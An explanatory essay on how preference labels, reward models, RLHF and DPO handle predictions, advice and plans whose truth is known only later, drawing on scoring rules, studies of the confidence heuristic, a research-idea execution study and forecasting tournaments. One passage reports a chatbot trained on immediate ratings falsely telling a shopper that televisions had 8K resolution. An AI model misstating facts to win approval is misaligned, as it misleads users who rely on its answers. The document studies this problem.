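# Preference labels on claims whose truth is only known later

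## What a preference label records before the outcome is known

A preference label records that a rater judged one answer to a prompt better than another. The rater may be a person or another AI model. Companies that build language models collect many of these labels and train on them, because most of what people ask has no answer key. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics behind the method, that people often find it much easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one.

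Some answers can only be shown to be right or wrong later. A user asks whether a merger will close by the end of June, and the model gives a prediction. A charity asks how to double its donations in three years, and the model gives it a plan. Someone has two job offers, and the model advises taking the one in the other city. A rater can read and compare these answers on the day the model writes them, but cannot yet know how they will turn out.

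Such requests are common. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, found that practical guidance was among the three most frequent topics of conversation with OpenAI's chatbot. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that users asked what they should personally do in roughly 6% of conversations with its assistant Claude, and more than half of those conversations were about health or careers. That study used only transcripts, which end before the person acts.

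### From comparisons to a reward

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA built a public set of about 40,000 comparisons and includes the instructions given to raters. Three to five people judged each pair of answers. Each rater either chose one of six grades, ranging from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, or rejected both answers. They also wrote a sentence or two justifying their choice. They could check facts with a search engine but could not use AI tools. The team then averaged the three grades that agreed most and discarded pairs for which those three still differed widely.

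Training data usually keeps only the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer from a comparison, and omits the reasons for the choice. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. The prompt asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The second answer may have been preferred because the name was right, because it was cautious or because it was fuller, and the label is the same in all three cases.

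To turn many such labels into a score, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. We can also work backwards from raters' choices to the gap. If 60 raters in 100 choose B, the gap that fits is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in B's favour.

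A reward model is trained on preference labels to give each answer such a score. Developers usually take a language model and replace its final output layer with one that produces a single number. Training adjusts the model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding five points to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes no predicted preference, because only the differences matter. So a high reward means that raters would probably pick this answer over the alternatives, but it doesn't measure how true the answer is.

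Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts the reward model to work. Developers start from a model that they have already fine-tuned on good example answers. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the model towards answers with higher scores. A penalty holds it back:

maximise: average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty on it. Without the penalty, the model can start producing kinds of answers that the reward model never saw in training and scores inaccurately.

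Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets to the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the model that best solves the RLHF problem gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), up to a constant for each prompt. Solving for the reward gives

r(answer) = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

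The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry gap. The rest depends only on the language model's probabilities, so one can train on the labels directly. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and updates are largest for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

Neither method includes a step for checking whether a prediction came true. If the labels favour a feature of the answers that has nothing to do with accuracy, optimisation will push the model towards that feature.

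### When a claim can be checked

The two dates that matter for any label are the date the rater gives it and the date of resolution, when someone can check the claim against what happened. ("Resolution" also refers to the result of that check.) A rater gives a foresight label before resolution, and gives or revises a hindsight label after learning the outcome, real or simulated. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) draw this contrast in *RLHS*, where they argue that the helpfulness of advice lies largely in its consequences. A rater who scores a conversation the moment it ends therefore has to forecast those consequences, and the answer being rated can influence the forecast.

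In the paper's example, a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the shopper that two of the three sets on offer had it, when neither did. A shopper who rates the chat on the spot has no reason to mark it down. The example is a slightly awkward fit for an unknown future, because the specification already existed and the chatbot had access to it, while the shopper did not. Whether a rater can check a claim depends on what information the rater has, as well as on when the rating is made.

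With that proviso, claims sort into four kinds.

| Kind of claim | Example | What a rater can check when labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable now | "Spain won the 2024 European football championship." | The claim itself |
| Checkable soon | "This merger will close by 30 June." | The terms of the deal and the record of similar deals; the outcome follows in weeks or months |
| Checkable after years | "The new rail line will carry 40,000 passengers a day by 2036." | The assumptions, and how earlier lines did |
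| Never directly checkable | "Turn the job down," said to someone who then takes it | The reasoning only; nobody will observe what refusal would have led to |

A claim can move up the table as time passes. A claim about the championship result was a forecast until the final whistle. The last row is different because the result of advice that nobody followed never becomes known. When people do follow advice, we can see how things went, but not how they would have gone otherwise. Plans have the same problem, with the added difficulty that people change them along the way.

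Wang and colleagues instructed their raters to skip most claims of this kind. Raters judged correctness as of July 2024 and skipped any task that needed later knowledge. They also skipped requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, such as "Which stock should I invest in?" This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but the resulting data contain little about the claims in the lower rows. The list of exclusions does not include career questions or business plans, however. When a question has no definite answer, raters should generally prefer the response that addresses the uncertainty. This rule would help them reject an answer that flatly promises a result, but it doesn't help them choose between two answers that express different degrees of uncertainty.

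Spending more effort on each label would not let raters verify claims whose truth is only known later. The guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) are demanding by the standards of the field. Raters read two long research reports in full, spend 10 to 15 minutes on a pair on average, and must then choose one, with no ties allowed. That is enough time to find a contradiction or a made-up fact, but if a report forecasts next year's demand for copper, the rater can't know when labeling whether the forecast is correct.

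Agreement among raters does not establish that a claim is true. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 after filtering, which is close agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among careful people with a search engine is decent evidence of truth on a factual question, but on an unresolved one it may show only that they found the same answer convincing.

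AI raters also judge responses without knowing the outcome. To reduce flattery in relationship advice, Anthropic had Claude write two responses to each invented scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written description of how the model should behave. The grader can tell whether a response is frank, but it can't check whether the couple stayed together, because the scenario is invented and has no real outcome.

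### Scoring a probability once the outcome is in

Forecasters developed ways to grade uncertain claims long before language models existed, and these methods provide a standard for judging preference labels.

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the claims come true. For example, about 70% of the claims that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% come true. Calibration can only be measured across many forecasts.

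The Brier score applies to a single claim. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores, and the log score's penalty grows without limit as a forecaster approaches certainty in something false. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

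Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they really believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other report does equally well. (They count higher scores as better; the literature uses both conventions.) For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

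p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is uncertainty that the forecaster cannot reduce. The second is the penalty for stating anything other than p.

The score is named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who wanted to grade weather forecasts without giving forecasters a reason to misstate what they thought. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". His worked example covers ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. Stating 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, because they gave higher probabilities on the occasions when it did rain. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice those of the yes-or-no version used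 here.) The constant 30% is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella, so calibration, though desirable, is only part of accuracy.

### One merger, two answers

Suppose the merger in the table has a true 70% chance of closing by 30 June, meaning that seven in ten deals in the same position would close on time. Answer A gives the chance as 70% and Answer B gives it as 90%, but the two are otherwise equally well written.

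| | If the merger closes (70%) | If it does not (30%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, Brier | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Answer B, Brier | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Answer A, log | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| Answer B, log | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |

A is the better forecast on both rules, but B will look better whenever the merger closes, which happens seven times in ten. Even ten independent mergers of this sort may not show that A is better. A comes out ahead on the Brier score only if at least three fail to close, which has about a 62% chance of happening.

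Which answer scores better also depends on the scoring rule. Someone who asks which answer came closer to the truth, and averages the plain distance between forecast and outcome, gets 0.42 for A and 0.34 for B. B therefore scores better than A, and an answer of 100% would score better than both. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, uses this distance as its example of a rule that is not proper, because the best policy under it is to claim certainty whenever an event is more likely than not.

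The calculations above require the outcome, or at least the true probability of 70%, and a rater who labels the pair in March has neither. The label can still be informative if the rater knows how often announced mergers close on time. The rater's estimate need not be very precise, because A has the better expected Brier score under any estimate below 80%. But the rater has to form that estimate and then judge each answer by its distance from it, and the usual instructions don't include either step. Raters are told to choose the answer that is more helpful, correct and clear, and here they have two numbers, some supporting reasons and a tone of voice to go on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. With the merger, nobody can yet say which answer is wrong, and it is unclear what a rater rewards in that case.

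## How people rate predictions, advice and plans before the outcome

For more than twenty years, psychologists have put people in roughly the same position as a rater labeling the merger pair in March. They show participants a forecast, withhold the outcome, and ask how good the forecast is or whether they would act on it. Most participants are students or online workers with no guidelines to follow, and they usually judge an adviser or a statistical model instead of two chatbot answers. The experiments therefore show which way untrained judges lean, but trained raters may lean less.

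### The confidence heuristic

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had each stated how likely several stocks were to rise. One adviser was fairly well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also judged that adviser to be more knowledgeable and, in the third experiment, to have made more correct calls. Price and Stone proposed that people use a confidence heuristic, assuming that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

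Confidence and accuracy often go together, as Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility*, although the link can be weak. Someone with nothing else to go on may reasonably treat confidence as a sign of accuracy. To see what happens when confidence is no guide to accuracy, they ran experiments that varied the two independently. Participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. An adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body then gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level, and participants could revise their guess. Confident advisers stated an average confidence of 95%, and unconfident ones 30%. Some advisers of each kind were right five times in a row, and others were wrong five times in a row.

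In the second of the two studies, 131 participants never found out how their adviser had done, just as a rater giving a foresight label doesn't know the outcome. They rated confident advisers as more credible than unconfident ones (3.54 against 3.20). They also moved 93% of the way from their own guess to a confident adviser's, but only 60% of the way to an unconfident adviser's. Accuracy had no effect on either measure. Advisers who were right every time scored 3.34 for credibility, and those who were wrong every time scored 3.40.

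Another 120 participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right. With this feedback, they penalized overconfidence. Advisers who were wrong scored 2.39 if they had sounded sure and 2.98 if they had not, while accurate advisers scored above 4 either way.

The remaining 126 could buy this feedback in exchange for a lottery ticket. Of those with an unconfident adviser, 53% bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. This is worrying for labelling because a rater with a search engine faces a similar choice, and a confident answer may make them feel less need to look up how often such mergers close on time.

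*Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) reports experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice to customers. Advisers were overconfident even when each customer had only one adviser, and became more so when several competed for the same customers. Overconfidence helped them sell. A press report on the game, reposted by the investing blog Crossing Wall Street as *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, adds that buyers in later rounds tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but that their preference for confidence more than outweighed this. Preference labels set up the same kind of competition between answers, since training favours whatever the winning answers have in common.

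Raters might also prefer extreme probabilities without believing that the adviser knows more. Sah and colleagues credit the psychologists Keren and Teigen (2001) with suggesting that extreme forecasts appeal because they separate the possibilities more sharply. A forecast of 52% hardly helps someone decide whether next year will be warmer than this one. On this account, a 90% chance that the merger closes looks more useful than a 70% chance, whoever gives it.

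The choice of which event to name matters too. *Predicting the weather or the economy?* (2015), a publisher's summary of eight studies by Rajesh Bagchi and Elise Chandon Ince, describes how people reacted to forecasts of a 70% chance and a 30% chance of the same event, such as a basketball team winning. Neither forecast is more certain than the other, because a 30% chance that Team A wins is a 70% chance that Team B does. Participants nonetheless thought the 70% forecaster more confident and more trustworthy, assumed that she had done more research, and judged her prediction more accurate. They were attending to the event in the sentence and ignoring its complement. "There is a 30% chance that the merger misses its deadline" may therefore get a lower rating than "there is a 70% chance that it closes on time". (Yeung (2014), in *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions*, found a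 related effect in people who already knew the result.)

### When uncertainty carries no penalty

In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, Gaertig and Simmons (2018, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*) found that people mostly do not dislike uncertain advice. This suggests that a model does not generally need to hide its doubts to get good ratings.

Their design separates how sure the adviser seems from how certain the advice is, which usually go together. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives the wordings. In some of the studies, participants predicted sports games on the day of play, with advice based on betting markets. An adviser might state flatly that the Chicago Cubs would win, or begin the same prediction with "I am not sure, but I think". The adviser might instead express uncertainty in the advice itself, by putting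 the Cubs' chances at 57%, calling them "more likely" to win, or predicting a total score between 197 and 217 points in a basketball game.

Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were "not sure", but not to advice expressed as a probability, a range or "more likely", which they sometimes rated higher than a flat prediction. When choosing between two advisers, most favoured the one who gave uncertain advice. The exception was the word "probably", which people disliked from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident.

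*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023) reports 12 more studies by Gaertig and Simmons, which went beyond ratings and choices to test whether people act on advice. The 17,615 participants could earn money for accurate forecasts. Typically, they predicted the total points in an American football game and then saw a statistical model's best guess, say 45. Some also saw an interval, such as a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. Everyone then chose whether to submit their own number or the model's. Adding the interval made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the model's number. This small effect was statistically significant in only five of the ten sports studies, but it was in the same direction in 11 of the 12 studies.

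This is only partly reassuring, because intervals made advice more attractive whether or not the advice was good. In some of the studies, the researchers gave participants more or less random numbers as advice, and adding an interval made those more attractive too. A rater who favours an answer because it contains a range may therefore be rewarding the format of a careful forecast without any evidence that the forecast was made carefully.

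These findings conflict with the confidence heuristic less than they seem to, because the studies compare different things. Gaertig and Simmons's first set of studies compared a probability with a flat prediction about sporting events, where people know that upsets happen and a flat prediction is plainly an overstatement. In Price and Stone's experiments and those of Sah and colleagues, both kinds of adviser gave numbers, but one kind gave more extreme numbers. People seem willing to accept that an event is uncertain, but they think less of an adviser who appears to know little about it. "A 57% chance" sounds like something the adviser worked out, whereas saying "I'm not sure" or being only 30% confident in one's own estimate sounds like a lack of knowledge.

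So in the merger example, raters probably wouldn't prefer an answer that simply said the deal will close to Answer A's 70%. But Answer B gives 90%, and the older experiments suggest that raters would prefer that to 70%.

How strongly people favour confidence depends on who is rating. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose tempting answers are wrong. People who scored low took high confidence as a sign of expertise. People who scored high tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless certainty seemed possible. So a developer cannot assume that all raters are biased to the same degree, or even in the same direction.

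Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers looked more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. Advisers could even look more expert with lower average confidence, provided their confidence varied more. This is a sensible cue, since someone who knows a subject should be surer of some things than of others. But a rater who sees only one forecast per answer can't use it.

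### Preferring an answer that might be exactly right

Many questions about the future, such as how long a job will take or what it will cost, call for a single number rather than a probability. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, ran 16 studies on what people want from such a number and found mainly that they care more about being exactly right than about how far off they will be on average. Going from a perfect forecast to a slight miss bothers them a good deal, but each further increase in error bothers them less, so missing by 22 feels hardly worse than missing by 20.

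In one study, 250 people saw how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had, from none to five, and predicted the number on the next flower. The flowers they saw had a mean of 3.2 spotted petals, a median of 4 and a most common value of 5. About 68% of participants gave a number within half a petal of 5. Two of the studies included a short numeracy test, and people who did better on it were more likely to predict the most common value, so innumeracy is a poor explanation for that choice. In a further set of studies, participants chose between statistical models with money at stake, and they preferred models that were exactly right more often over models that avoided large errors.

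This could affect a label. Suppose that a homeowner asks how long a kitchen renovation will take, and that similar jobs take 8 weeks in 40% of cases, 10 weeks in 30% and 20 weeks in 30%. The mean is 12.2 weeks. One answer estimates 8 weeks and another estimates 12.

| | Estimate of 8 weeks | Estimate of 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being exactly right | 40% | 0% |
| Expected squared error | 44.4 | 26.8 |
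| Expected square root of the error | 1.46 | 2.07 |

Squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, favours 12 weeks. The square root of the error, which is one simple way to represent the flattening Dietvorst describes, favours 8 weeks. A rater whose preferences follow the square root would choose the 8-week answer even with perfect knowledge of how long such jobs take.

That answer is also the optimistic one, because a few delays are often much longer than the rest. Dietvorst used lightly altered records of a real flight, which most often left at 6:10 but left at 6:18 on average because of a few very late departures. People who prefer the most likely time, 6:10, are ignoring those late departures.

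If one answer opens with "I'm not sure" and the other gives a percentage, the label will partly reflect that difference, even when both express the same belief. It would remove some of the problem if both answers named the same event, gave a probability, and left out opening disclaimers. For quantities, it would help if both gave the same kind of estimate, either an average or a most likely value, and the rater were told which. These changes would still not help a rater decide whether 70% or 90% is the better forecast.

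### Forty-three research ideas, before and after

Plans have many more parts than the advice and forecasts in these experiments, which are a sentence or two long. Testing a plan is also expensive because somebody has to carry it out. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid researchers to do this.

The plans were research proposals from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), an earlier study by the same three people. The proposals were in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. All of them concerned new ways of prompting language models and had to be small enough to carry out within three months. Human experts wrote some, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the others. Experts reviewed the proposals without knowing who wrote them, and judged the AI ideas more novel and slightly less feasible.

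For the second study, 43 researchers each named topics they would like to work on, and the team randomly assigned each of them an idea from those topics. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea, and none of them knew which kind they had. They spent an average of 103 hours writing code, running experiments and describing the results in a short paper. They could change details such as the datasets or the methods used for comparison, but not the proposed method, and made about three changes per project. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

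The scores below are averages on a scale from 1 to 10. "Effectiveness" before execution means how well reviewers expected the method to work, and afterwards it means how well the method worked in the experiments.

| | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
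| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Expected effectiveness is the measure closest to a prediction. The early reviewers' scores were about right on average for human ideas but almost two points too high for AI ideas.

Their written comments suggest why. Many early reviewers scored an idea on the assumption that it would work. One wrote that a proposal would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that this was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". The comment is reasonable, but the score next to it doesn't measure the idea's prospects. Suppose one plan has a 60% chance of producing something worth 5 points, and another has a 20% chance of producing something worth 8. The first has an expected value of 3 points and the second 1.6, but a reviewer who assumes success will prefer the second.

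Early reviewers also gave credit for planned work that was never done. An AI-generated idea called "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" included a plan for native speakers and cultural experts to rate the model's outputs, and one reviewer said this analysis could be a major contribution. The researcher who ran the project replaced the human judges with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained about the lack of human evaluation. Six of the 24 AI-generated ideas had a planned human evaluation replaced in this way, and none of the human ideas did. Removing these six from the analysis did not change the main result.

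In another case the researcher dropped part of an AI proposal because the dataset it named did not exist. An early reviewer could have caught that with a search. The later reviewers commented far more on the choice of baselines, the rigour of the experiments and the resources needed to run the method, all of which are easier to judge when there is an experiment.

### Why the fall is significant and the final gap is not

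Scores fell significantly more for AI ideas than for human ideas on all four measures. After execution, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly on any measure when each idea was counted once. Counting each of the 181 reviews separately does put human ideas significantly ahead on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. But counting by idea is safer, because four or five reviews of one project are not independent evidence about human and AI ideas.

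The fall is significant even though the final difference is not. Si and colleagues argue that this is because ideas vary widely in quality, and subtracting each idea's early score from its late score removes this variation. This explanation is weak because the ideas that scored well early mostly didn't score well late. For effectiveness, the correlation between early and late scores was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ideas. For excitement among AI ideas it was −0.32, so the more exciting proposals tended to become the less exciting papers. When two sets of scores are uncorrelated, subtracting one from the other adds noise. If both are equally spread out, the differences are about 1.4 times as spread out as either set.

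Before execution, AI ideas led human ideas on effectiveness by an average of 1.17 points. Afterwards they trailed by 0.66. The difference between the two groups' changes is therefore 1.83 points, which is 2.8 times the final gap, while the noise grew by less than that. But almost two thirds of the 1.83 points is the early lead, which was already highly significant. The test supports the conclusion that early reviewers saw an advantage in the AI ideas that later reviewers did not, but it doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

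The low correlations are also uncertain. With only 24 ideas, an observed correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Noise in individual reviews, which can be large, also pulls the figure towards zero. In *LitPivot* (2026), a study of a tool for developing research ideas, two experts rated ideas only on whether they were well grounded in the literature. Their agreement started at 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and reached 0.80 only after three rounds of discussion and rewriting of the guidelines, which took well over two hours. The early scores may therefore contain more information than the correlations suggest, but there is little sign that they could rank these ideas reliably.

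### Could something else explain the drop?

The team assigned ideas at random within each topic, so regression to the mean should not have lowered the AI ideas' average much. If the team had instead picked the AI ideas with the best early reviews, some would have been chosen because their reviewers were generous, and their scores would have dropped on a second review whatever their quality. In a random sample, overrated and underrated ideas should roughly cancel out. The AI group could still have received more than its share of generous reviews by chance. With 24 ideas, that might explain part of the 1.88-point fall, but probably not all of it, given that the human average held steady.

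The change of reviewers is a more serious worry. The two panels were different people from similar populations, and they used different forms. On the later form, a 5 for effectiveness meant mixed results with small gains, and reviewers were instructed to judge the work as a short paper. A stricter panel or form should have lowered the scores of both groups of ideas, because reviewers did not know which group an idea came from. This may have happened with the overall score, which fell by 0.63 points for human ideas. But the human ideas' scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness barely changed, so general strictness explains almost none of the change on those measures.

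Perhaps most prompting methods give middling results once someone tries them, and reviewers then score nearly all of them around 4 or 5. The scores of AI ideas would then fall further simply because they started higher. I find this a plausible description of the numbers, and it would weaken any claim that AI ideas are worse. But it would not justify the early ratings, because it implies that the higher scores they gave AI ideas did not correspond to better results.

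Differences between the people who carried out the ideas could also explain the result. *IdeaScientist* (2026), a paper on systems that generate research ideas, notes that executing an idea also tests the skill of whoever implements it. Researchers with AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 for the other group. But they reported knowing their topics slightly better, and reviewers gave the two groups almost identical scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original proposal. Another 23 researchers started but did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons. Poor execution is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though 43 projects are too few to rule out that it contributed.

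The study is better evidence about raters than about the ideas AI systems produce now. The raters were experienced researchers judging proposals in their own field, and the advantage they saw in the AI ideas disappeared after about a hundred hours of work on each idea. The ideas all concerned prompting, and the AI ones came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The study also does not show why the AI ideas were attractive at first. It did not vary how confidently the proposals were worded, so the drop in their ratings does not test the confidence heuristic.

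### What later studies add

Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, compared 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. A judge that read only the final text rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and letting it look up related papers did not prevent this. Those ten choices aren't necessarily mistakes, because an untested rewrite could be the better idea. But the researchers had often arrived at their version because an experiment went badly or a paper changed their minds, and the final text may not show this.

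Refining a proposal raises the same difficulty, because a revision that pleases a reader may improve the plan or only its description. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026), motivated mainly by the gap that Si and colleagues found, studies which draft ideas are worth refining. It rightly does not claim that the refined proposals would lead to stronger finished research.

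*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) lists several studies that score ideas against later citations, awards or benchmark results instead of relying on readers' opinions. It notes that none of the approaches it reviews requires a proposal to state what result would refute it. A proposal that did so would let early raters assess whether its test could really show the idea to be wrong, and would settle in advance what to check once the results arrive.

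## What forecasting tournaments show about sounding right and being right

Si and colleagues recruited people who spent more than 4,000 hours testing 43 research ideas. A prediction takes much less work to test, because someone only has to write it down precisely and wait. Forecasting tournaments do this with hundreds of questions, and many also collect the forecasters' written reasoning, so researchers can compare how convincing the reasoning sounds with how accurate the forecasts were.

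### How a tournament works

Tournament organisers write questions that will have a clear answer by a fixed date. One question in 2019 was whether North Korea would launch a ballistic missile of medium range or longer between 20 June and 30 September. North Korea fired several short-range missiles in that period but didn't test a medium-range one until 2 October, so the answer was no. Without such precise wording, a commentator who had predicted "more missile tests this summer" and one who had predicted restraint could both have claimed success.

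Forecasters give a probability for each possible answer, can change it at any time, and often add a paragraph explaining it. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual scoring. The organisers compute a Brier score for each day the question is open and average the daily scores. Someone who gave a merger a 70% chance of closing for 20 days and 95% for the last 10 would score 0.061 if it closed, so most of the score depends on the earlier, harder forecast.

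Because some questions are much easier than others, organisers often standardise the scores by comparing each forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. They also need a lot of questions. Ten deals like the merger were too few to show reliably that 70% was the better forecast. It takes about 60 independent deals to give the 70% forecaster a 95% chance of outscoring the 90% one, and serious competitors are usually more closely matched than that. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, a forum post about these contests, argues that so many questions leave forecasters too little time to think about each one.

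### Experts with one big theory

The psychologist Philip Tetlock started this line of research with a study he published as *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. Over about two decades, he collected more than 80,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. As a group, they did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends.

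Some forecasters did better than others, and how they reasoned mattered more than their credentials or their politics. Tetlock used two names from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most events with one big theory, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and doubt all of them somewhat. Foxes were more accurate and better calibrated. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialty, where they knew enough to build a persuasive case for whatever their theory implied.

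Experts whom the media often consulted were also more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. Perhaps fame makes people overconfident, or perhaps editors prefer guests with a simple, confident story. The data can't separate these explanations, but either way, an audience choosing experts before the outcomes were known did not end up with the best-calibrated ones. Raters who give foresight labels are in the same position, since they also judge claims before the outcomes are known.

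### Whether good forecasters stay good

Critics blame American intelligence agencies both for threats they miss and for false alarms, as Tetlock and Mellers (2011) note in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*. Without scores, it is hard to tell a bad forecast from an unlucky one. IARPA, the research agency that serves the intelligence services, began funding forecasting tournaments. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered with the Good Judgment Project, which they launched in 2011 partly to find out whether some people are naturally better at prediction, according to Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) in *Superforecasting*.

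Its volunteers were much better calibrated than Tetlock's experts had been. Moore, Swift and colleagues analysed three years of the project's data in *Confidence calibration in a multiyear geopolitical forecasting competition* (2017) and found that confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. The volunteers knew they would be scored, which may partly explain why they were better calibrated than the experts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

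Each year the project put its best performers, roughly the top 2%, in teams together and called them superforecasters. If they had reached the top by luck, their scores should have fallen back to average the following year. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) reports later scores for participants who regularly explained their forecasts. The scores are standardised, so 0 is average and higher is better.

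| | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Other trained teams | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Untrained people working alone | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.07 |

The superforecasters stayed ahead, but the table overstates how much of their lead came from individual skill, because they also had one another as teammates. Mellers and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that superforecasters are partly discovered and partly created. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in their 2015 book on the project that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next. A track record is therefore good evidence about a forecaster, but building one takes many resolved questions.

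### Picking out the accurate forecaster from the reasoning

A rater comparing two answers has only the text to judge by, with no track record to consult. Karvetski and colleagues used software to score tens of thousands of forecasters' rationales and tested how well the text predicted accuracy.

They measured whether the writer used a comparison class, a set of similar past cases that shows how often such things happen. On the North Korean question, one forecaster wrote about what Kim Jong Un does when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last launch of this kind was in 2017, which at least suggests a rough frequency. They also measured dialectical complexity, the extent to which a writer weighs opposing considerations rather than listing reasons for one side.

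The correlations with accuracy were positive but modest. If both measures follow a normal distribution, a correlation of r means that, of two forecasters, the one who scores higher on the feature is also more accurate with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. The last column gives this probability.

| Feature of the rationales | Correlation, 2019 tournament | Correlation, Good Judgment Project | Chance of picking the better of two forecasters |
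|---|---|---|---|
| Use of comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 | 56–60% |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 | 56–59% |
| Tentative words such as "perhaps" | 0.17 | 0.03 | 51–55% |

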